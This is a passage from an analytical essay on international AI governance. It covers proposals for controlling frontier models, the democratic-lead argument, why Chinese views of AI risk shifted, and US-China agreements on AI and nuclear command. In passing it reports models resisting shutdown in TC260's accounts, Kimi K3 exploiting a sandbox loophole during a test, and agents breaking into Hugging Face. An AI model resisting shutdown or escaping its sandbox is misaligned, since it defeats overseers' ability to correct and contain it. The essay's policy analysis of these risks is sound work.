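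The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) extends this approach worldwide. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, including those of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, so support isn't confined to the West or to liberal democracies. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to do their job, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Convening states is a much weaker power than ordering a halt, so the state with the dangerous model would keep the final decision.

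In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wants national governments to go further immediately. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also fears human extinction, but most of his remedies are legal. Companies would need a license to develop a system and another to release it, executives would face criminal liability for significant harm, and countries would shut unsafe companies out of their markets.

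A network of regulators could gain some enforcement power by restricting companies' access to markets. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organization inspired by the bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. It would check whether each country's regulators were doing their job, and members could refuse AI products from countries that failed, so inspectors would not need the power to close laboratories.

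Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a twentieth of it, and no court would exist after human extinction. Licensing is better because it applies before the harm occurs, but the regulator needs a test it can trust. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a state in an arms race would probably put its most dangerous model in that category.

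### Democracies in the lead

Supporters of democratic leadership worry most about who controls powerful AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic points to the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and believes that a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI would be among the greatest threats to a safe transition.

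Anthropic also argues that a clear American lead would be safer than a close race. If American and Chinese developers are level, both have reason to skip tests and their governments have reason to delay regulation. Amodei told Jordan Schneider in an interview that in an even race it would be rational for both sides to keep pushing ahead. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules. Anthropic doubts that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

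Anthropic wants the US government to tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead in AI. China would then have to negotiate from a weak position that American policy had helped create.

Realists, who hold that states have no government above them and so must rely on their own power, would recognize this reasoning. But a strict realist would trust an overwhelmingly powerful democracy little more than an equally powerful dictatorship. The preference for democracies comes from liberal thought, including Kant's argument that republics are slower to go to war because their citizens suffer the hardships of war. Zhao complained that Kant's peace works only between states with similar institutions. Supporters of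 a democratic alliance accept that limit and base the alliance on similar institutions.

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to such a coalition. It had 24 member countries in June 2026, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU joined that month, so a government can regulate AI strictly at home and still join an alliance. But the alliance may encourage looser regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration favoring growth over strict regulation.

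American officials reject anything more global. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in February 2026, in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he instead called for "real AI sovereignty", a goal that Chinese officials could endorse in the same words. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Washington still talks to allies about responding to particular security threats. Amodei wants more than this and asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models, so wanting democracies to lead doesn't require opposing all global rules.

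Alvin Graylin thinks the story of an AI race is false. Interviewed by Lindsay in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that China regulates AI more than the United States or Europe does and had checked over 700 models before release. That undermines the claim that China will never slow down for the sake of rules, but it does little to answer the fear of repression, because the checks cover the models' political output.

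His argument about chips is stronger. He said a Chinese food delivery company had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips, and that it was only a few months behind the American leaders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce just 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both claims can be true, since 4% of Nvidia's huge output may be enough to train one strong model but not to run thousands of experiments or serve a billion users. In that case the controls would slow China down without securing a lead of a year or two. A lead makes the world safer only if the companies that hold it use it to work on safety, which American companies competing with one another may not do.

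Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wanted America to lead in AI but also feared that AI could cause human extinction. In June 2025 he told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that America was in two races with China. He said it should win the race for commercial and military advantage, but that the race to superintelligence could only be "survived", and he was open to a narrow deal with Beijing if each side could verify it. But both races use the same chips, researchers and models, so a country that competes as hard as it can in one also advances in the other.

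### Dong Ting on defining the greatest risk

Dong argues that the definition of AI risk is contested because the facts are uncertain. Nuclear weapons have measurable dangers, such as blast and radiation, but AI has no agreed measure of danger, so countries and companies choose a story about risk first and work out the technical threats afterward. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while European talk of trustworthy AI builds on Europe's experience of regulating data. China describes AI safety as a global public good, and Dong treats this too as a chosen story, one that challenges Western dominance.

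The Decoder reports that some Western critics similarly accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The chip controls Anthropic recommends would hurt its Chinese rivals.

But a definition isn't wrong just because the people promoting it benefit from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. An interest does affect how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose the probability that a danger is real is 10%. A disinterested expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning raises the probability to 50%. A company that profits from fear of the danger might warn 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises the probability only to about 14%.

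The company's warning is weak evidence for the danger, though not a reason to doubt it. Warnings that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, TC260 described models that resisted shutdown even though it serves a government that puts development first, but it took those cases from industry reports. The best evidence is what outsiders can check for themselves, such as logs of a model's actions during a test.

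Dong's matching of definitions to countries has also become much less accurate since September 2025. A year later, the White House was playing down worries about control, while European leaders were calling for control of frontier models. In November 2026, *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival. Dong could reply that the interests changed, but the theory explains very little if every change of position counts as a change of interest.

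The argument works better for the word "greatest". Whether a model can break out of its test environment is a question of fact, but whether that danger matters more than a surveillance state, or than poor countries going without AI, depends partly on values. When a government or company ranks these dangers, its interests are a good reason to ask whose losses it ranked lowest.

Dong accepts that real dangers exist however people define them, and recommends letting countries try out different rules in "competitive governance laboratories". This is a sensible way to find the best rule for labeling AI-generated videos, because a country that chooses badly can copy a neighbor. It doesn't suit the risk of a model escaping when nobody could recall it, because one country's failed experiment would harm the others before they could learn from it.

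## Whether the traditions explain how China sees AI risk

Dong Ting traces national differences over AI risk to interests, but Bing Song thought the classical traditions were probably part of the reason there was much less panic about existential risk from AI in the East than in the West. If so, new evidence of danger may not change Chinese attitudes much, and other governments would need arguments for joint limits that don't depend on fear. If instead Chinese experts were calm only because their models were weak, they should become more worried as the models improve.

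### Four explanations for Chinese calm

Song's case rests mainly on non-anthropocentrism and an acceptance of change. People who never placed humans above all other beings should find it less shocking if a machine surpasses humans. Daoist teaching has many immortals, so a digital mind could be one more kind of super-being. The acceptance of change comes from the *I Ching*, or Book of Changes, which treats reality as constantly changing. Song quotes its translator Richard Wilhelm, who wrote that "there is no situation without a way out".

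Song also points to the philosophers' doubt that machines will surpass humans, but people from any culture could share that doubt, and events could prove it wrong. Song admits that a human-centered outlook is still prevalent in industrializing China, so most Chinese people may lack the belief that is supposed to keep them calm. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for philosophers than for engineers or officials.

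In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group offers a technological explanation instead. Lu says that when Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough.

Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a similar account on September 17, 2026. Five days earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. A reporter asked what Huawei thought of such calls. According to ifeng, Xu replied that people in China may sense AI's risks less than Americans do, and that Chinese developers need to speed up until they can feel those risks. He added that development and risk management have to be balanced. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

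Huawei sells chips to the companies he wants to speed up, so the advice suits his business, but the premise could still be true. The advice is dangerous because a developer that discovers a risk only when it reaches it may have no time to respond.

Another explanation is the Party's fear of disorder. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School writes that the Party considers society inherently unstable and sees its task as preventing *luan*, or chaos. Its leaders learned from the crisis of 1989 and the fall of the Soviet Union to detect grievances early. They regard AI as an instrument rather than an uncontrollable force, and the Party has to answer for AI's effects. An official with this outlook would worry about mass unemployment or a viral rumor before rogue AI.

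The last explanation is that concern about catastrophic risk spread to China through scientists with foreign colleagues. The four explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should be calmest | What should increase alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Culture** | People who hold the traditional beliefs, in any country | A gradual change in those beliefs |
| **Lagging models** | People far from the most capable models | Better Chinese models |
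| **Fear of disorder** | Officials who see no threat to the Party's control | AI that causes unrest or escapes the Party's authority |
| **Foreign contact** | Experts without foreign colleagues | Joint meetings, papers and statements |

More than one explanation can be true. A scientist might learn of a danger from a colleague abroad, get attention once Chinese models improve, and persuade officials by describing it as a threat to public order.

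### How China got an AI safety institute

The best evidence for foreign contact as an explanation is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstruct its history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They date concern about AI risk among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

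That November, China joined an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, and some Chinese experts began to want one too. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, at a summit in Paris.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, which has had American ties since its founding. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It doesn't test models, though some of its members do.

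CnAISDA focuses on catastrophic risk, which the cultural hypothesis does not easily explain. By contrast, France and India did not discuss the possibility that AI might be hard to keep under control when they announced their own institutes in January 2025.

The government may not share that concern. Singer and colleagues think it backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Contact also cannot explain all the early warnings. logogram describes a 2015 article in which Huang Tiejun, later the head of the Beijing Academy, predicted a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain and improve itself. He hoped humanity would merge into it, though he was unsure whether it would bring angels or devils. He ended the article with a line from Alan Turing translated into Classical Chinese, so he had at least read foreign work on the subject. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for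 a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was worried about how unreliable the neural networks of the time were. His warning suggests that Chinese scientists did not need frontier models to take loss of control seriously.

Experts' public statements in China may not reflect what they believe. logogram notes that experts avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. Most of the remarks logogram quotes were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. But some experts may talk about AI safety to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. Contact could therefore have led more people to talk about catastrophic risk than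 to worry about it.

### What lists of principles can show

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the eight governance principles that China's expert committee issued in 2019 with seven requirements from a European Union expert group. They found that the European list sets limits, such as that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese list gives developers goals to work toward, such as eliminating prejudice as far as possible. They trace the Chinese approach to Confucian trust in virtuous government, and the European one to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism.

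The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it was never strong evidence of a cultural cause. With only one list on each side, the contrast could just as easily come from the political systems or the committees' instructions. The gentle tone was also not a sign of lax regulation, since China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022.

Lists of principles can also hide disagreement. Both lists include privacy, but Fung and Etienne point out that Europeans want protection from the state as well as from companies, while the Chinese principles leave the state with full access to personal data. Both lists also include safety, but a committee can write "controllable" without believing that a machine might escape, so comparing the lists cannot show how much either committee feared a catastrophe.

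Fung and Etienne rely partly on Confucius, but they also mention China's economic growth, favorable media coverage and the late arrival of cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about oppressive high-tech futures. They say the Chinese public has had little desire to think about "existential risk" since the early 1990s, but they cite no survey to support this.

Fung and Etienne's account of Japan further weakens the cultural explanation. Japan has a similar Confucian and Buddhist background, yet they find low trust in government there and a doomsday mood that dates back to the atomic bomb. The Japanese are still fairly optimistic about AI, which Fung and Etienne attribute to long familiarity with robots in factories and health care.

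### What Chinese and American respondents want from AI

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, put questions directly to 116 Chinese people, 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans. Each person read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered animals, and then described an ideal version. The percentages below follow from the average scores on two-way choices:

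| | Chinese | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance of control over the AI (1–5)** | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| **Importance of a connection with it (1–5)** | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| **Preferred an AI with autonomy** | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| **Preferred an AI that sets the terms of interaction** | 52% | 20% | 20% |

Ge and colleagues still found the main differences between Chinese and European American respondents after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. This finding is better evidence of a cultural difference than any list of principles. Accepting autonomous machines could also affect safety, because autonomous systems are harder to supervise.

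The survey does not show that the classical traditions caused the difference. In a separate pilot survey, Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to want the environment to influence the person. But Ge and colleagues did not ask about this in the main survey, so they could not check whether people with this outlook cared less about control. They also asked no one about Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist beliefs. The Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that other, unmeasured differences between the samples could explain the results.

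Group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people valued control, so people differed far more within each group than between groups. The Chinese average of 3.72 was still well above the midpoint of the scale. None of the imagined systems was dangerous, and someone can want a friendly household assistant and still fear a superintelligence.

### Public optimism and expert worry

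In public surveys, people in China are much more positive about AI than people in the West. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries online between March 20 and April 3, 2026. According to Malay Mail (2026), 85% of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States. AI excited 83% of the Chinese respondents and 33% of the Americans.

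Such optimism doesn't require Chinese philosophy. In Malaysia, where most people are Muslim, 70% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Ipsos's summary, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, also describes Latin Americans as more excited than Europeans and North Americans.

An earlier KPMG survey of 47 countries produced a similar gap. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes Vivian Wang of The New York Times, who reports that 69% of people in China thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang suggests the gap may come from how each country has deployed AI and how its leaders talk about it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* finds greater trust and acceptance across emerging economies in general. This is consistent with Bequelin's history of China, in which the economy grew roughly a hundredfold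 in four decades and most people saw technology improve their lives.

Economic development doesn't explain everything, however. Fung and Etienne cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of people in Singapore, 69% in South Korea, 67% in India, 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan considered AI good for society, compared with 37% in France. Four of those five Asian societies are rich, and the fifth, India, has no Confucian tradition. Most people in Taiwan are also optimistic about AI even though they don't live under the Party.

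None of these surveys measures fear of catastrophe very well. A person who expects AI to cure diseases and also sees a 5% chance of disaster could truthfully say that it has more benefits than drawbacks. People in China may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

Chinese students in one survey were optimistic about AI but also worried about it. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% took the opposite view. Yet the students ranked existential risk third among the dangers from AI, ahead of inequality. They ranked surveillance first, although Fung and Etienne had written that most Chinese people consider facial recognition and big data beneficial for public safety. The students were still less worried about AI than about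 nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change or pandemics.

No comparable recent survey of AI researchers in China seems to exist. Surveys elsewhere suggest that the answers would depend heavily on the questions. In the survey that Roussel and colleagues cite, which asked researchers for probabilities, more than a third put the chance of disaster at 10% or higher. By contrast, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* puts concern about existential risk at 3%, though a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. AI researchers as a whole don't seem panicked, so Song may have been comparing Chinese philosophers with an unusually alarmed group of Westerners.

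*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This supports the contact hypothesis, since people can learn the safety arguments from foreign colleagues. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

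Collections of individual opinions don't establish how China sees AI risk. ifeng reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said nobody in China talks about AI doom. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, quotes Chinese warnings of human extinction. The quotations disprove Huang's claim, but they don't show that such warnings are common.

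### The change in official wording since 2024

Official documents offer a clearer test, because their warnings grew stronger within two years while the classical texts stayed the same. TC260 went from listing loss of control as a future danger to describing models that had resisted shutdown, and *Qiushi* printed its sentence on human survival. The classical texts alone therefore cannot explain the change. Meanwhile, the White House began to play down worries about control, and Chinese official texts came to express more alarm than it did. If culture determined how worried the two governments were, the gap between them should have stayed about the same.

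Song could reply that the hypothesis was about philosophers and the public, not standards committees. Culture might also limit alarm even when other causes raise it. Two years of documents cannot rule that out, but they show that other causes can overcome any such effect.

The improvement in AI models fits the timing well, and Lu links the stronger official language to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Chinese companies had also begun to encounter the problem themselves. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warned that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy".

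Foreign contact also fits the timing. Chinese experts signed the international statements of 2023 before TC260 published its first framework, and people in Beijing could read about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Chinese models improved as these contacts multiplied, so the dates alone cannot separate the two explanations. Together, improving models and foreign contact explain the change much better than culture does.

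The Party's fear of disorder better explains what has not changed. Compulsory standards still put political content first, and Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. But the fear of disorder dates to at least 1989, so it cannot by itself explain why China's own warnings grew after 2024. A full explanation also needs a new development, such as AI that can act without permission.

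Some of the earlier calm may also have reflected a difference in vocabulary. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realize, and that Westerners overlook this partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Foreigners who search only for Chinese equivalents of "existential risk" could miss discussions of the same dangers.

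### Zhao Tingyang and new readings of old texts

Few people know the Chinese classics better than Zhao Tingyang, but that knowledge evidently did not keep him from fearing that superintelligence could end human existence. Andrew Yao is at least as alarmed. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao spent much of his career at American universities, which could help explain his fear.

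Zhao's alarm alone doesn't refute a claim about a general tendency, and it may come from his wide reading of Western philosophy. But he is not the only exception. Song finds that Confucian scholars are the most alarmed group, although they worry more about family bonds than extinction. Song's collection also includes Zhao's warning and Chenyang Li's calm view, and both men draw on Chinese thought.

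The tradition seems to have shaped Zhao's solution more than his worry about AI. He fears a machine that can rewrite its own rules, as an American engineer could. His proposal to bring that danger under a tianxia system is much more distinctive.

A defender of the cultural hypothesis could say that people are now reading the tradition in a new way, and that the texts allow it. Song finds reassurance in the *I Ching*, but the same book warns that frost underfoot means solid ice is coming. One of its commentaries adds that the *junzi* does not forget danger while at rest. The researchers at Fudan likewise used the old story of the physician Bian Que to argue for treating AI risk early.

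This reply keeps the tradition relevant but weakens it as an explanation. If the *I Ching* can justify calm in one year and alarm in another, something outside the book must determine which passage people choose. The tradition may still affect how persuasive a warning sounds to Chinese listeners. But to explain their attitudes, a defender would have to predict which reading people will adopt and under what conditions.

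### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful survey would measure traditional beliefs, access to advanced models and contact with foreign researchers in the same people. It should include Taiwan and Singapore, where much of the population shares these traditions but the Party does not govern. If culture matters most, engineers there who hold the traditional beliefs should be as calm about AI risk as similar engineers in Beijing. If access to powerful models matters most, engineers at leading laboratories should be more worried than those at weaker ones, whatever their traditional beliefs.

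Researchers could test the effect of contact by comparing scientists who narrowly won a fellowship abroad with those who narrowly missed one. The groups would otherwise be similar, so any later difference in their concern about AI risk would probably come from the fellowship. For officials, budgets would be more informative than interviews. If regulators spend a hundred times as much on testing for forbidden content as on testing whether a model resists shutdown, their priorities are better explained by fear of social disorder than by worry about losing control of AI.

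A good survey would also ask separately how likely a loss of control is and how bad it would be. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that machines will replace humanity and rates how bad that would be at 100 out of 100, while another thinks the chance is 20% but rates it only 10. Multiplying chance by badness gives 2 in both cases, so the engineers might give the same answer to a single question about how worried they are. Non-anthropocentrism should mainly lower the badness rating, while distance from the frontier should mainly lower the estimated chance. The first engineer might support strict limits after seeing a model escape its laboratory. The second already thinks replacement is more likely, and would have to be persuaded that it matters whether humans remain.

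## Agreement on limits without agreement on reasons

Governments that fear AI for different reasons can still support the same rule. The best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that UNESCO committee members with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. P. C. Chang, who represented the Republic of China in the drafting, argued for keeping references to God and nature out of the text so that people of every tradition could accept it.

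If states can limit AI on the same terms, the United States and China can forbid the same acts without settling whether humans hold a special place among beings, as long as both object strongly enough to the same outcome.

### Rawls, Taylor and Sunstein

John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a democracy can be stable when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same political principles for its own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe kept such truces, and either side was likely to break them once it became stronger.

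An AI agreement based only on interest could fail when those interests changed, most likely when one country was about to pull ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972. By 2002 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States wanted defenses against other countries, so it left the treaty. Rawls thought an agreement would be more stable if each party supported it for its own moral reasons, but this may be hard to apply to AI agreements because he was writing about citizens who share a constitution, and states do not.

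The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took up the international case in an essay on the conditions of an unforced consensus on human rights. He separates a norm of conduct from the philosophy that justifies it and the legal form that enforces it. A Western lawyer may defend a norm against cruelty by appealing to individual dignity, while a Buddhist reformer in Thailand reaches much the same norm from the principle of non-violence. Taylor thinks the parties can agree on the norm first, but he expects them to need some understanding of each other's reasons later, or every dispute over how to apply the norm will revive their distrust.

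Judges who disagree about why free speech matters can still agree that a particular speaker should not go to prison. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. He thinks staying silent about the deeper question shows respect, since nobody has to give up their most basic beliefs. He also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone opposes cruel punishment, for example, but not everyone thinks the death penalty is cruel. Most of what the American and Chinese governments have agreed on about AI is of this second kind.

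### What harmony adds to coexistence

The Confucian idea of harmony without sameness, that different things can adjust to and complete one another, is partly compatible with all three theories. None of them requires the parties to think alike, and Chenyang Li would add that thinking alike would be a loss.

But the Chinese idea of harmony demands more than coexistence. Two states that leave each other alone out of fear are coexisting, but Li would not call that harmony, and Rawls would not call it an overlapping consensus. Rawls would be satisfied if each had its own moral reason for keeping the peace, even if they never discussed those reasons. Harmony also requires them to keep correcting each other, just as Yan Ying served his ruler by speaking up. Taylor comes closest to this with his hope for mutual understanding, and Sunstein is furthest from it because he recommends silence.

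The advice to stay silent and the advice to be frank are compatible if the silence is about philosophy and the frankness is about facts. An American official doesn't need to tell a Chinese counterpart what makes human life valuable, but should tell them if an American AI agent has escaped and may be inside a Chinese network. Preventing a catastrophe requires this part of harmony, frankness about facts. A fuller harmony, in which the two sides complete one another, would be welcome, but rivals can limit a dangerous technology without it.

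### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park, which recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature". They resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies at home. The declaration allows each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

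The declaration created no legal duty for any government or company, but it led to the scientific reports that Bengio chairs and to further summits. Six months later in Seoul, governments agreed to work out thresholds for severe risk. China took part but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI and the United States refused. Both countries had accepted the general statement about catastrophe, but they no longer signed the same texts once the wording became more specific or the political emphasis changed.

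### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further on a much narrower subject when they met in Peru on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American and Chinese accounts contain this commitment in nearly identical terms. It binds the two governments politically, but it isn't a treaty and neither side can inspect the other's systems.

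People with very different beliefs could support it. The reasons below are reconstructions, since neither government explained its own:

- **A Confucian** could cite Mencius, who told a king that blaming a bad harvest for his people's deaths was like stabbing a man and saying, "It was not I; it was the weapon." A ruler who let a machine decide would have the same excuse.
- **A Party theorist** could start from Mao's rule that the Party commands the gun. A weapon that launched itself would be outside the Party's command.
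- **A liberal** could say that citizens must be able to hold someone responsible for a decision that might kill them all. They can vote out a president or put a general on trial, but not a program.
- **A strategist** could point to September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

In Rawls's terms, the strategist's support is the least secure. If new missiles left leaders only two minutes to respond, or if an enemy seemed able to kill them all in a first strike, a strategist might decide that automatic retaliation deterred war better than human judgment. The others' reasons don't depend on the speed of missiles. A government that holds several of these reasons is therefore a safer partner than one that has only the strategist's.

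They would also disagree about a system that recommends a launch and proceeds unless the leader cancels it within five minutes. The strategist would ask how often the system raises false alarms. The Party theorist might accept it as long as the Party's leaders can cancel the launch. The liberal would object that missiles could be launched without anyone deciding to launch them. The Confucian would object that five minutes leaves no time for an adviser to object. The 2024 sentence does not settle the case, because both governments could describe a right to cancel as "human control".

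Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, a contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), calls the consensus "a clear red line". He also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants both sides to consider the possible benefits, so his red line must allow some uses of AI in those systems. He proposes that other nuclear powers adopt the principle, and that China and the United States extend it to other strategic weapons.

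Neither has happened in the form he suggests. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision. The later joint US-China sentence covers only the decision itself. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The three leaders gave no time frame, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

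### From possible guardrails to joint guardrails

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to resume a dialogue between their governments on AI that had met once, in Geneva in 2024. Trump said afterward that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* by the Hong Kong philosopher Brian Wong (2026). By September, neither government had signed anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

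On the day of his Washington summit with Xi that month, Trump ruled out guardrails. He said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. These commitments oblige the two governments to talk but place no requirements on developers.

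Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague, warns that a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A hotline would let the other country explain before anyone retaliates. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in February, said dialogue must not "drift toward" it. Trump told reporters as he left the White House after the summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026).

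Eight weeks later Trump sounded quite different. He and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, shortly after Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

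The Chinese record is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government put on its own website. It differs from the American statements on nearly every point:

| | **American statements** | **Chinese record** |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | The leaders agreed to do "some joint guardrails" | Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks |
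| **Human control** | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |
| **Military use of AI** | Part of what the leaders agreed | No mention |
| **Status** | An agreement | Something Xi called for |

The last row matters most because Xinhua distinguishes what the leaders agreed from what Xi urged. It reports an agreement in Shenzhen to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" between the countries, but presents the sentence on AI only as Xi's advice. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the article describes no safety mechanism.

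Chinese accounts of summits are short, and Xi may well have agreed to more than Beijing published. But because of the omission, an American who accused China of breaking the military understanding would have no published Chinese text to cite. Both governments put the nuclear commitment on record in 2024, so it is the stronger agreement, even though the one Bessent described would cover far more weapons.

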